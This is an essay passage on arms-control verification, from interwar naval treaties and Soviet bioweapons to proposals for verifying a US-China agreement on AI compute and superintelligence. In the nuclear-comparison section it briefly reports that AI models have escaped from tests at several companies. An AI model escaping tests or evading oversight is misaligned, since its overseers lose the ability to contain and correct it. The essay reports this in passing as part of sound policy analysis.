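He ended the agreement that April, four weeks after Britain promised to defend Poland. In its memorandum to London, the German Government (1939) claimed that the limits had always depended on friendship between the two countries, and that Britain's "encirclement policy" had removed this basis. It also stopped exchanging information about warships, because it thought such exchanges required "open confidence".

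In the *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939), ten weeks before the two countries went to war, Britain answered that the limits existed to prevent a wasteful race in armaments, so bad relations were no reason to drop them. The exchange of information was meant to remove unfounded suspicions. Neither side had a right to withdraw on its own, and Britain asked how Germany would make sure that nobody left a new agreement that way. So the argument that a pact needed trust came from the dictator's government, and the democracy rejected it.

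Britain did gain something from the agreement. The historian Joseph Maiolo has argued that the Admiralty wanted to steer Germany towards a conventional fleet of big ships, which Britain knew how to fight, and away from one designed to attack merchant shipping. Germany began the war with 57 submarines, only about half of them suited to the Atlantic. The agreement was not the only reason for this, since German steel was scarce and Hitler put his army and air force first.

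The political damage was greater. In April 1935 Britain, France and Italy had jointly condemned German rearmament. Two months later Britain approved some of it without consulting France. Hitler had received a more generous treaty after breaking the previous one, which can't have made him more reluctant to break another.

### How seven other agreements fared

The agreements in the table are well-known cases rather than a representative sample.

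| Agreement | Terms | Means of checking | Compliance | Detection and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan could have three tons of battleships for every five American or British tons | Spies and the press | Japan broadly kept the battleship limits but built some overweight cruisers. It left at the end of 1936, after two years' notice | Rivals missed much of the excess weight. They started building battleships again when the limits ended |
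| Partial test ban, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, under water or in space | Satellites, seismographs and air samples | The superpowers tested underground instead. Some tests leaked debris across borders | Each complained about the other's leaks, and both stayed in |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | None built in. States can complain to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme | The West was suspicious by 1980 and had a key defector in 1989. Russia admitted the programme in 1992 |
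| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Few defences against missiles, and new early-warning radars only at a country's edge, facing outwards | Satellites | The Soviet Union built a giant radar deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk | American satellites found it in 1983. The Soviets admitted the breach in 1989 and took it down |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors and satellites | Both sides destroyed their missiles by 1991. Washington says Russia later built a banned type | The United States accused Russia in 2014 and left in 2019 |
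| Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention, 2013 | Syria would give up all its chemical weapons | Inspectors | It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but kept using sarin and chlorine | International investigators blamed the government. America bombed it in 2017 and 2018 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions | Inspectors, cameras and seals | Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping the main limits | The United States left in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and inspectors reported it |

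Governments kept limits better when outsiders could easily see whether they were complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why the naval powers could agree to limit battleships without inspectors. These ships took years to build, usually in open yards, and spies could count them. The Admiralty advised in 1932 that spies might miss a small excess of tonnage but would readily find a large one. The *Bismarck* suggests that this was a little too confident, since spies missed its 7,000 extra tons. But even a battleship 20% over the limit didn't change the balance of naval power.

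The test ban covered only tests that instruments could detect from outside the country. In early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on all tests, and the Soviets offered three. They couldn't agree, so they left underground tests out of the ban. This achieved much less than a full ban would have, but it didn't require either side to trust the other.

Finding a violation doesn't make it stop. The Soviet Union spent six years claiming that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect negotiations, and that it then keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The radar and the biological programme partly support this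 complaint, though the United States did denounce the radar publicly. The American withdrawal from the INF Treaty and the bombing of Syria are evidence against the complaint.

An arms control agreement can be worth having even if it only partly succeeds, as in Syria. The Syrian government used sarin on its own people in 2013 and joined the convention a few weeks later under threat of American attack. It cheated, but it also gave up most of a large arsenal in the middle of a civil war, so the army could no longer use those chemicals and rebels could not capture them.

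The United States, a democracy, abandoned the Iran nuclear deal before Iran did. Opponents of the deal objected, for instance, that some limits would expire and that it didn't cover missiles. These were real reasons to want a better deal, and they would have applied even if Iran had complied perfectly. By 2021 Iran was enriching some uranium to 60%, above the deal's limit of 3.67%. The United States had also left the ABM Treaty in 2002, after giving the six months' notice it required.

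### One government and two treaties

The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States took formal charge of the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had already ended America's offensive programme in 1969. Soviet officials had promised to end theirs, but over the next few years they expanded it, largely through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other medicines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

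In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence didn't believe this explanation, but some respected American scientists found it plausible, and nobody could inspect the plant. The Biological Weapons Convention let a state complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

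The West learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

Some people in the programme apparently thought that America was cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found nothing like his own laboratories. Although this claim is convenient for a former weapons maker, it is believable because the convention gave Soviet scientists no way to check on America either.

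Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 by the middle of 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. Each country also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

The two governments took years to agree on this. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, and the Soviets refused. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials later realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have roamed secret American factories. In the second round, the Americans suggested monitoring only one factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted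 ones. Soviet leaders also dropped their objections, because they had decided that their generals were using secrecy more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

From 1988 to 1991, Soviet officials were destroying missiles in front of Americans while Biopreparat continued its work. Gorbachev led the country throughout, though people dispute how much he knew about the laboratories early on. The same government behaved very differently under the two treaties, so its character can't explain the difference. The obvious explanation is inspection, which would lower *q* in the earlier comparison between racing and a ban, the chance that the rival cheats and gets the technology first.

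The comparison is imperfect, though. The Soviets badly wanted the INF Treaty because it removed American missiles in West Germany that could have reached Soviet territory in minutes. They had much less to gain from giving up biological weapons, since America had already given up its own. Inspectors would also have had a harder job at Biopreparat than at Votkinsk, because flasks are far smaller than missiles and a vaccine factory can make biological weapons with much of the same equipment.

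Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. According to American officials, Russia started flight-testing a banned cruise missile in 2008, which Russia has always denied. The inspections may have deterred violations while they lasted, but inspectors visited only declared sites and might well have missed a new missile. By 2007 President Putin was also complaining that the treaty no longer served Russia's interests while other countries built missiles of the kind it banned.

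A government can also openly stop sharing information about its weapons. In 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. This was bad for the treaty, but the Americans knew immediately that they would have less information about Russia's weapons.

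### Why an honest government might refuse inspectors

Arms control is rare, even though it could save a great deal of money. States spent $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect. With enough access, the rival would notice any cheating at once and wouldn't need to trust the state. But inspectors also see other things, and a government may fear what its enemy will do with that information.

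In their model, one state could secretly build a new weapon, and the other could respond by arming or attacking. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep a deal if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

On the right, *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, *G* is what the cheat would gain from the weapon, and *k* is the programme's cost. On the left, *S* is the largest reward the deal can offer for complying. The cheat loses it if the programme succeeds, since everyone then knows about the weapon, or if the programme fails and the other party detects it, which has a chance of *τ*.

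Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *λ* is 0.2, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. The other side then needs at least a 62.5% chance of detecting the programme. If the weapon is worth 50 instead of 40, it needs 87.5%. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons is therefore easier to check than a ban, because one secret bomb gives a country little advantage over a rival with 100 but a large one over a rival with none. Hitler's 35% limit was also easier to check than a ban.

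The second condition for a deal is that inspections don't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep its side of the bargain. There is no deal if one government needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. In an appendix, they show that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

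By 1996 Saddam Hussein's Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and had suspended its weapons programmes, though he planned to restart them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office that guarded him. That office was also in charge of hiding weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to go there. But the United States was trying to get Iraqis to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. An inspector searching a palace for weapons would also learn how to get past its guards.

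Many American officials took Saddam's obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman think the war wouldn't have happened without the trade-off. That is probably too confident, because some people in Washington wanted Saddam gone whatever weapons he had. But officials made a serious mistake by treating a dictator's refusal as proof. Saddam had cheated before and was refusing inspections again, but this time there were no weapons to find.

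Democracies have refused inspections for similar reasons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed them because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had promised to help defend France, and the head of the navy feared that the French would stop believing this promise if they saw the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would discover too much about its defences in the Philippines.

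Technology can ease the trade-off. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of nuclear missiles in 1964 but agreed to limit them in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. An outside monitor who reports only whether a state is complying can also help, if both sides believe that the monitor is impartial and has no spies on its staff. The limit can also be one that inspectors can check far from military secrets. The Iran deal put monitors in reactors and centrifuge plants but kept them away from army bases. Critics rightly called this a gap, but Iran might have refused a deal that opened its bases.

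A government's politics matter in practice because a closed state has more to lose from the same inspection than an open one, even when it isn't cheating. In a country with a free press and privately owned factories, inspectors reveal little that isn't already public. In a police state, the army may own the factories, and the government may want to hide corruption, poverty or dissent from its own people as well as from foreigners. This difference supports part of what Stimson feared at Potsdam.

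### Are democracies more reliable partners?

A few famous treaties are too small a sample to show whether dictatorships cooperate less in general. *Beneath the Surface* (Leeds and Davis, 1999) examined the whole range of friendly and hostile behaviour between pairs of states from 1953 to 1978. More democratic states tended to be more cooperative, especially towards other democracies. Non-democracies tended to be more hostile and less cooperative towards democracies.

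This gives some support to people who distrust dictators. But nearly all those years fell in the Cold War, when most rich democracies were allies against the same enemy. They might have cooperated well because they were allies rather than because they held elections. The study also covers everything from trade talks to threats, so it can't show how often a dictatorship breaks a particular arms treaty.

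In a separate 1999 article, Leeds studied credible commitments over the same period. She reasoned that democratic leaders find it harder to go back on a promise, because voters can punish them, but that a leader who can't easily change course takes a bigger risk by cooperating with one who can. She found that two democracies, or two autocracies, cooperated more readily than one of each. If she's right, the pair in the thought experiment is the kind that cooperates least readily.

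Autocracies differ from one another too. Mattes and Rodríguez (2014), in *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, used a large set of events coded from news reports between 1990 and 2004 to compare how one-party states, military governments and personal dictatorships cooperated with other countries. They expected one-party states to be better partners because their leaders have to answer to colleagues and can't change policy on a whim, and the evidence broadly supported this. China was one of the one-party states, so it's misleading to judge its government by the average dictatorship, let alone by Hitler.

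More cooperation isn't always good, since a dictator may reliably keep a promise to help another dictator. Cottiero and Haggard (2021) cite Mattes and Rodríguez in a discussion of regional organisations run by authoritarian governments, which can work together to block democracy and keep each other in power.

Dictatorships also appear to keep agreements better in some areas. By 2013 foreign investors had taken India to arbitration 9 times, Canada 15 and Mexico 19, but had never taken Belarus, Qatar or Swaziland. These figures are weak evidence, because autocracies may have attracted fewer investors or settled their disputes quietly. Still, they are not what we would expect if free countries always treated foreign partners better.

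### Would they have complied anyway?

States tend to sign treaties that require what they already intend to do. Suppose that 100 countries sign a ban on some weapon and 90 of them never wanted it. If five of the other ten cheat, the compliance rate is 95%, but the ban has failed to stop half the countries that wanted the weapon.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this criticism. They thought that compliance was high mainly because most treaties required little. Von Stein (2005) found a similar problem with a promise by some members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments in foreign currencies. Countries that made the promise did restrict payments less, but most of the difference arose because the countries that chose to make it were already less likely to restrict them.

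Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* describes a school of thought in which arms treaties merely reflect what powerful states already want. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that governments may also negotiate to gain an advantage, which was one of the Nixon administration's aims in negotiating the ABM Treaty. If a state accepts only limits that hurt its rival more, its later compliance is weak evidence of its trustworthiness.

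Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to get them. The countries most interested in a bomb often stayed out, including India, Pakistan and Israel, so simply comparing members with non-members would overstate the treaty's effect. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) adjusted for this by estimating each country's general willingness to join such treaties from its record of joining others. They found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

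That is better evidence than a list of countries without bombs, though it can't rule out every other explanation. A government might be happy to join treaties on landmines or chemical weapons but feel differently about nuclear weapons. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006.

Two other kinds of selection affect the record. Undetected cheating is counted as compliance. Anyone assessing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1978 would probably have judged the Soviet Union compliant. Governments also mostly avoid agreements they can't check, so existing treaties are likely to cover unusually visible weapons. A high rate of compliance with limits on battleships and missile silos is therefore weak evidence of how a rival would behave under a ban on something it could hide in an ordinary building.

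### How rivals learn to trust each other

Governments can revise their judgment of a rival's character. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as an estimate that changes with evidence. A state may prefer mutual restraint, or it may want to exploit anyone who holds back. Its rival can't tell which, but it can watch for gestures that an exploitative state would lose too much by making.

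Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think a rival is 30% likely to be the first kind. A speech about peace should leave your estimate at 30%, because both kinds of state make such speeches. Then the rival pulls an army out of a region you have been worried about. If nine in ten states of the first kind would do that, but only two in ten of the second, your estimate should rise to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. Another gesture that is equally strong evidence would take it to about 90%. To count as evidence, a gesture has to weaken a state enough to put off one that plans to attack, while still being safe for one that doesn't.

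Kydd uses this to explain the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as America under the INF Treaty. In 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million, and in 1989 he withdrew from Afghanistan and let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe. An ambitious conqueror would hardly have done this. Western leaders were right to trust him more in Europe, but these steps were almost no evidence about Soviet biological weapons, which Biopreparat was still working on.

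Rivals may not need to get that far before they sign an agreement. Vaynman has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that many begin when a government becomes less sure of its view of a rival, often because of political upheaval in the rival's country. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat won't bother to negotiate. If its certainty falls towards 50%, a deal with close monitoring becomes worth the risk, even though the rival may still cheat.

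Vaynman's example is a meeting in a Miami hotel room in September 1987, when President Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Three months later, with those doubts unresolved, Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which included inspections. The Soviet Union was still a one-party state with a secret police, and under Stimson's first plan Reagan would have waited for that to change. On Vaynman's account, it was enough that Soviet politics had become hard to predict and that inspectors could guard against the risk.

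Kydd's test would also have helped the British in 1935. Hitler's shipyards couldn't have reached the 35% limit for years, so he gave up almost nothing by accepting it, and the British learned very little about his plans from his acceptance. He still presented the limit as a great concession, and his government later described it as "unique in the history of the Great Powers".

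## Can an AI agreement be checked without trusting the other side?

The superpowers could check compliance with the INF Treaty because missiles are large objects that leave factories through a gate. A trained AI model is a file that people can copy and satellites can't see. But companies need huge numbers of specialised chips to train the most capable models, so most plans for checking an AI agreement start with the chips.

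In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a team at Oxford examined several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. They still thought states could, with a serious effort, check rules about data centres within a few years. Rules about AI in mobile devices or weapons would be much harder to check.

### What outsiders can see

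Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are basic operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (four million billion billion) to train.

A machine that can do this quickly is hard to hide. The largest ones have more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). But the paper's list of more than 500 machines, compiled from public information, probably covers only 10% to 20% of the world total. Governments would therefore need the chipmakers' sales records as well as press releases and satellite photographs. The sales records are fairly manageable because only a few companies design the best chips and only a few factories can make them.

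The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists things that governments could check now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, how much of it is used to train new models, where the training data came from, and whether the developer has run safety evaluations.

Algorithms and the uses of a finished model are much harder for outsiders to see. A researcher can carry an algorithm in her head, and a finished model can help a doctor or a hacker while running on the same chips.

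| What an agreement might limit | What could reveal it | How hard it is to check |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Buildings, power use, chip sales | Fairly easy |
| Large training runs | Activity inside those data centres | Possible with monitors inside |
| Small or scattered projects | Chip sales, informants | Hard |
| New algorithms | Papers, interviews, informants | Very hard |
| Use of finished models | Records kept by whoever runs them | Hard, and nearly impossible once anyone can download the model |

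### From declaration to whistleblowers

A check would begin with each government declaring its chips and data centres, but even an honest government might get this wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if smugglers have been bringing American chips into China, the Chinese government may not know where they all are, so it couldn't prove that it was complying even if it wanted to. For a deal, he thinks it matters more that the Chinese government can find China's chips than that the American government can. He would either enforce America's export controls properly or repeal them.

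The other side would then compare the declaration with records from factories and customers. If the records show that a country bought 10 million chips but it declares 9.8 million, somebody has to account for the other 200,000. Some will have broken, and the owners should be able to show the broken chips.

Next, inspectors would visit the declared sites and count. They would also need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice, because otherwise they'd see only what the host chose to show them.

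Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. The same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, so inspectors would have to monitor its work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to do this without letting them read everything. Devices called network taps record the data passing through the network. The data centre then commits to each record with a fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record later. Inspectors choose some records at random. A sealed computer with no outside connection checks whether those records match the work the operator declared, and the inspectors need to learn only the result.

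Random sampling can detect cheating even when only a small share of records are false. If 1% of the records are false and inspectors test 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But inspectors can only sample records from chips they know about.

Governments would use intelligence and whistleblowers to look for the rest. Satellites can spot construction and heat, and someone working on a secret project may report it. A defector exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. But informants are scarcer in a police state, so an agreement with China would have to rely more on physical evidence than one with Canada would.

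Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Suppose that three independent checks would each catch a secret project half the time. All three would miss it only one time in eight, so together they would catch it seven times in eight. That is slightly too low to make cheating a losing bet in the earlier version of the prisoner's dilemma where sole possession was worth 10, but a fourth check would raise the detection rate to about 94%. The checks have to be independent, though. If they all start from the same list of chips, one mistake in the list could defeat all of them.

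### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. Under it, America and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from getting more capable, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing systems.

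The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The upper limit is about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. They set it low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

They also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. The H100 is a leading Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 16 running at half speed would take about four years to reach the upper limit. Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would track down existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

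The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. In just over four years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²², so nobody would need permission to train it. Single discoveries can also cause jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

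The coalition would therefore prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and collect intelligence. I expect inspectors would find this ban the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because even a cooperative scientist can't prove that she hasn't been thinking about a prohibited topic.

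Countries would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the project by other means, presumably including force. The draft leaves much of the response to the members, so a potential cheat would have to guess how far they would go.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would go without some benefits of AI, America would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers. They answer that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, since perhaps one to ten people would control it. That's reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but less convincing for someone who thinks it's decades away, because the surveillance would start now and the danger might never arrive.

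They don't expect governments to sign such an agreement soon, and they propose building up to it in stages. They also think it must eventually cover the whole world. They estimate that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only America and China paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which contains a proposal called Plan A, in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes itself as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, America and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

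The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, says the team estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo says about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres.

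The equipment would be cheap by industry standards. The first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. These are the planners' own estimates for equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet, so the real cost may well be higher, but even several times that much wouldn't be a serious obstacle.

Developers would also publish nearly everything about their research, including how they train their models, while keeping their customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo prefers this to occasional visits from government auditors, who might not understand what they saw. If activity logs are public, rival companies and foreign scientists can read them immediately, and they have a strong incentive to report anything alarming.

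If either country broke the deal, the other could disable its new data centres. The chips would need a regular code from the rival, or the buildings would be within the rival's reach. For instance, America might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. The planners hope that seizing or wrecking a data centre in a third country would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at Virginia.

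Tom Davidson, a researcher who has criticised the plan, doubts that anybody would carry out this threat. A country that destroyed its rival's computers would lose its own in return. By then AI might run much of the economy, so a country that cheated could bet that the other side would tolerate the violation. Kokotajlo agrees that the damage would be huge and wants it to be, so that governments don't use the threat in a trade dispute. He also admits that governments might hold back when they should act, if a country claimed to have made superintelligence safe and the others were only fairly worried.

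Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. These figures aren't settled. Lawfare says Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of the odds of adoption, and according to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, the Plan A team was still correcting the scenario in late September.

Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so they could hardly accept Plan A at Kokotajlo's own figure of 15%. He thinks a permanent halt would eventually collapse, and that it's better to use the time a halt provides. Much of the remaining risk in his plan is unrelated to cheating; his greatest fear is that regulators will approve something dangerous despite having all the information.

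### Would a warning come in time?

Detection prevents breakout only if noticing the breach and responding to it take less time than the cheater needs to finish. The long Soviet denial over the Krasnoyarsk radar did little harm because a radar could not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage in the meantime.

AI could leave much less time. Kokotajlo imagines a country is one year away from superintelligence when it signs a deal in 2029. If it keeps building data centres, it might be about a month away by 2033. Suppose monitors notice a breach within a week and governments take two months to agree on a response. In 2029 that would leave more than nine months, but in 2033 the response would come too late even if monitors noticed the breach immediately.

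That's why the new data centres would be made easy to destroy. Davidson would rather not build them and let algorithms improve instead. Countries that went back to racing would then need years to build more data centres. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. The MIRI draft has a milder form of the same problem, since it leaves existing chips intact. Scher and colleagues say that if countries scrapped the chips and the factories too, breakout might take a decade or more. They kept them so that people could go on using AI, and because a harsher treaty would be even harder to win support for.

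A secret project outside the monitored data centres would be much slower. If progress depended only on computing power, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need about five and a half years to do what the other 98.5% could do in a month. Using a fuller calculation, the AI Futures Project estimates that the secret project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo has a reply to people who fear that a small project could reach superintelligence much faster. If a hidden cluster could do it in two years, the giant open data centres could do it in a few months, so those people should be even more alarmed about having no agreement. I think that's right, but it doesn't show that an agreement would work in that case, because the agreement would hold back the giant data centres while the hidden cluster kept going. The problem is worse under a complete halt like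 the one in the MIRI draft, because the open projects stand still and the hidden one has as long as the halt lasts to overtake them. Under Plan A, it has to overtake them while they keep advancing.

Algorithms are the weak point of both plans. One critic who commented on the announcement of Plan A expects researchers to discover a method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough. He wants to stop them from sharing such discoveries and to keep each country's officials in the other's laboratories at all times. Someone replied that both governments would then know the method and could use it secretly. Plan A tries to slow the search for new algorithms, but publishing research would also give a hidden project anything the open ones found.

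In Gan's model of a pause, too, an agreement needs more monitoring the longer it lasts. Both proposals suggest that checking large data centres could give several years of protection if it began before the last steps to superintelligence became short. Neither shows that inspectors could keep an agreement working for decades.

### Could inspectors steal the secrets?

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is unusually severe for AI, because an inspector who could read a data centre's memory might leave with a copy of the whole model, whereas an inspector at a missile factory can't take a missile.

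The sealed computers described above are an attempt to get round this. Their designers also keep the security parts as simple as possible, which should make them easier for each side to examine. Sealed computers might eventually be replaced by zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could then prove that it had trained the permitted model without sharing the model, though this isn't yet practical on the scale required.

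Plan A solves part of the problem by giving up secrecy. If everyone can read the research, there's less for an inspector to steal. This would mostly hurt whoever is ahead, which for now means American companies. They would be handing their methods to Chinese competitors, and a sceptical senator would probably object.

Military data centres are harder to check because neither government will want its rival to see how its AI chooses targets or reads intercepted messages. But an agreement that exempts them leaves out the projects that each side fears most. As a compromise, inspectors could count the chips that go into military sites without looking at what the chips do, much as inspectors sat outside the missile factory at Votkinsk. The permitted number would have to be too small for a quick breakout, and generals on both sides would argue that this was too few for defence.

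Declaring where the data centres are may be less dangerous than it sounds. In 1946 the Soviets had reason to fear giving America a map of their atomic factories, but the location of a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is usually known already.

### What exists today

Governments can already do the routine parts of checking an AI agreement. They can demand sales records, photograph sites, measure power use, interview staff and send inspectors. Many AI chips also have security features to protect their owners against hackers, and these could help with the checks.

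The technology for monitoring what chips do isn't yet good enough to convince an enemy. Scher and colleagues say that remote attestation, in which a chip reports what it is running, is at an early stage and could probably be evaded if inspectors didn't know where the chips were. Alexander thinks the equipment for Plan A would take one or two years to develop. He has recommended grants to groups working on it, so he has looked closely at the work but also has reasons to be hopeful.

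Friedman is less impressed in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He points out that, by the plan's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist. Work is behind schedule or hasn't begun on physical inspection, honest reporting, monitoring at scale and protection against side channels, which are accidental leaks of information through things like power use. Friedman says the scenario nevertheless jumps from immature prototypes to inspections of nearly all the world's chips.

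The engineers also need to know what to build. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some devices can check only one. For example, proving that a data centre is running an approved model is different from proving that it has followed an agreed training plan. Amodo makes these tools and would benefit from the demand.

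IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. This seems sensible even for people who don't want a treaty yet. Building a prototype would waste some money if nobody used it, but without one the two governments would have only each other's promises to rely on in a crisis.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Many of these ideas come from nuclear arms control. Gibbons notes that people looking for ways to govern AI have turned to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. She thinks the analogy is particularly useful for showing that both technologies can give one person an alarming amount of power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might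 eventually harm millions of people.

Private companies own most AI data centres, so a government needs legal powers to inspect them before it can promise anyone else access. Nuclear negotiators mostly didn't have this problem, because governments own their warheads and a president who signed a treaty could order his own forces to comply.

Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of a Foreign Affairs analysis, describes more differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Inspectors can account for uranium far more easily than for the parts of an AI system, and AI has uses in almost every industry. AI also hasn't caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Models have escaped from tests at several companies, but most people haven't felt any consequences, so these incidents are unlikely to sustain public pressure for controls. The analysis also warns against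 remembering nuclear control as more successful than it was.

These are good reasons not to copy nuclear treaties, but they are weaker objections to a treaty on chips than to one on models. Chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce physical objects made in a few places. This comparison applies to building the most powerful systems, but no longer applies once someone has released one.

The nuclear record also shows how talks can fail over details. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) begins his warnings about AI with the 1963 talks on a full test ban, when the superpowers disagreed about the number of inspections. They wanted inspections because instruments couldn't always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. AI monitors would also mistake innocent activity for violations. If they watched 1,000 sites and raised a false alarm at 1% of them each month, the two governments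 would have ten accusations a month to settle, even if nobody cheated.

Panda (2026), who comes to AI from nuclear policy, warns in *Trust, but P(verify)* against planning only for the worst case. No system would catch every violation, and a government that insists on catching them all will never sign anything. He calls definitions "really annoying (and critical)". Negotiators would have to define a training run, for example, and decide whether later improvements to a finished model count towards its total. He suggests that experts from both sides start meeting now, even if a deal looks unlikely.

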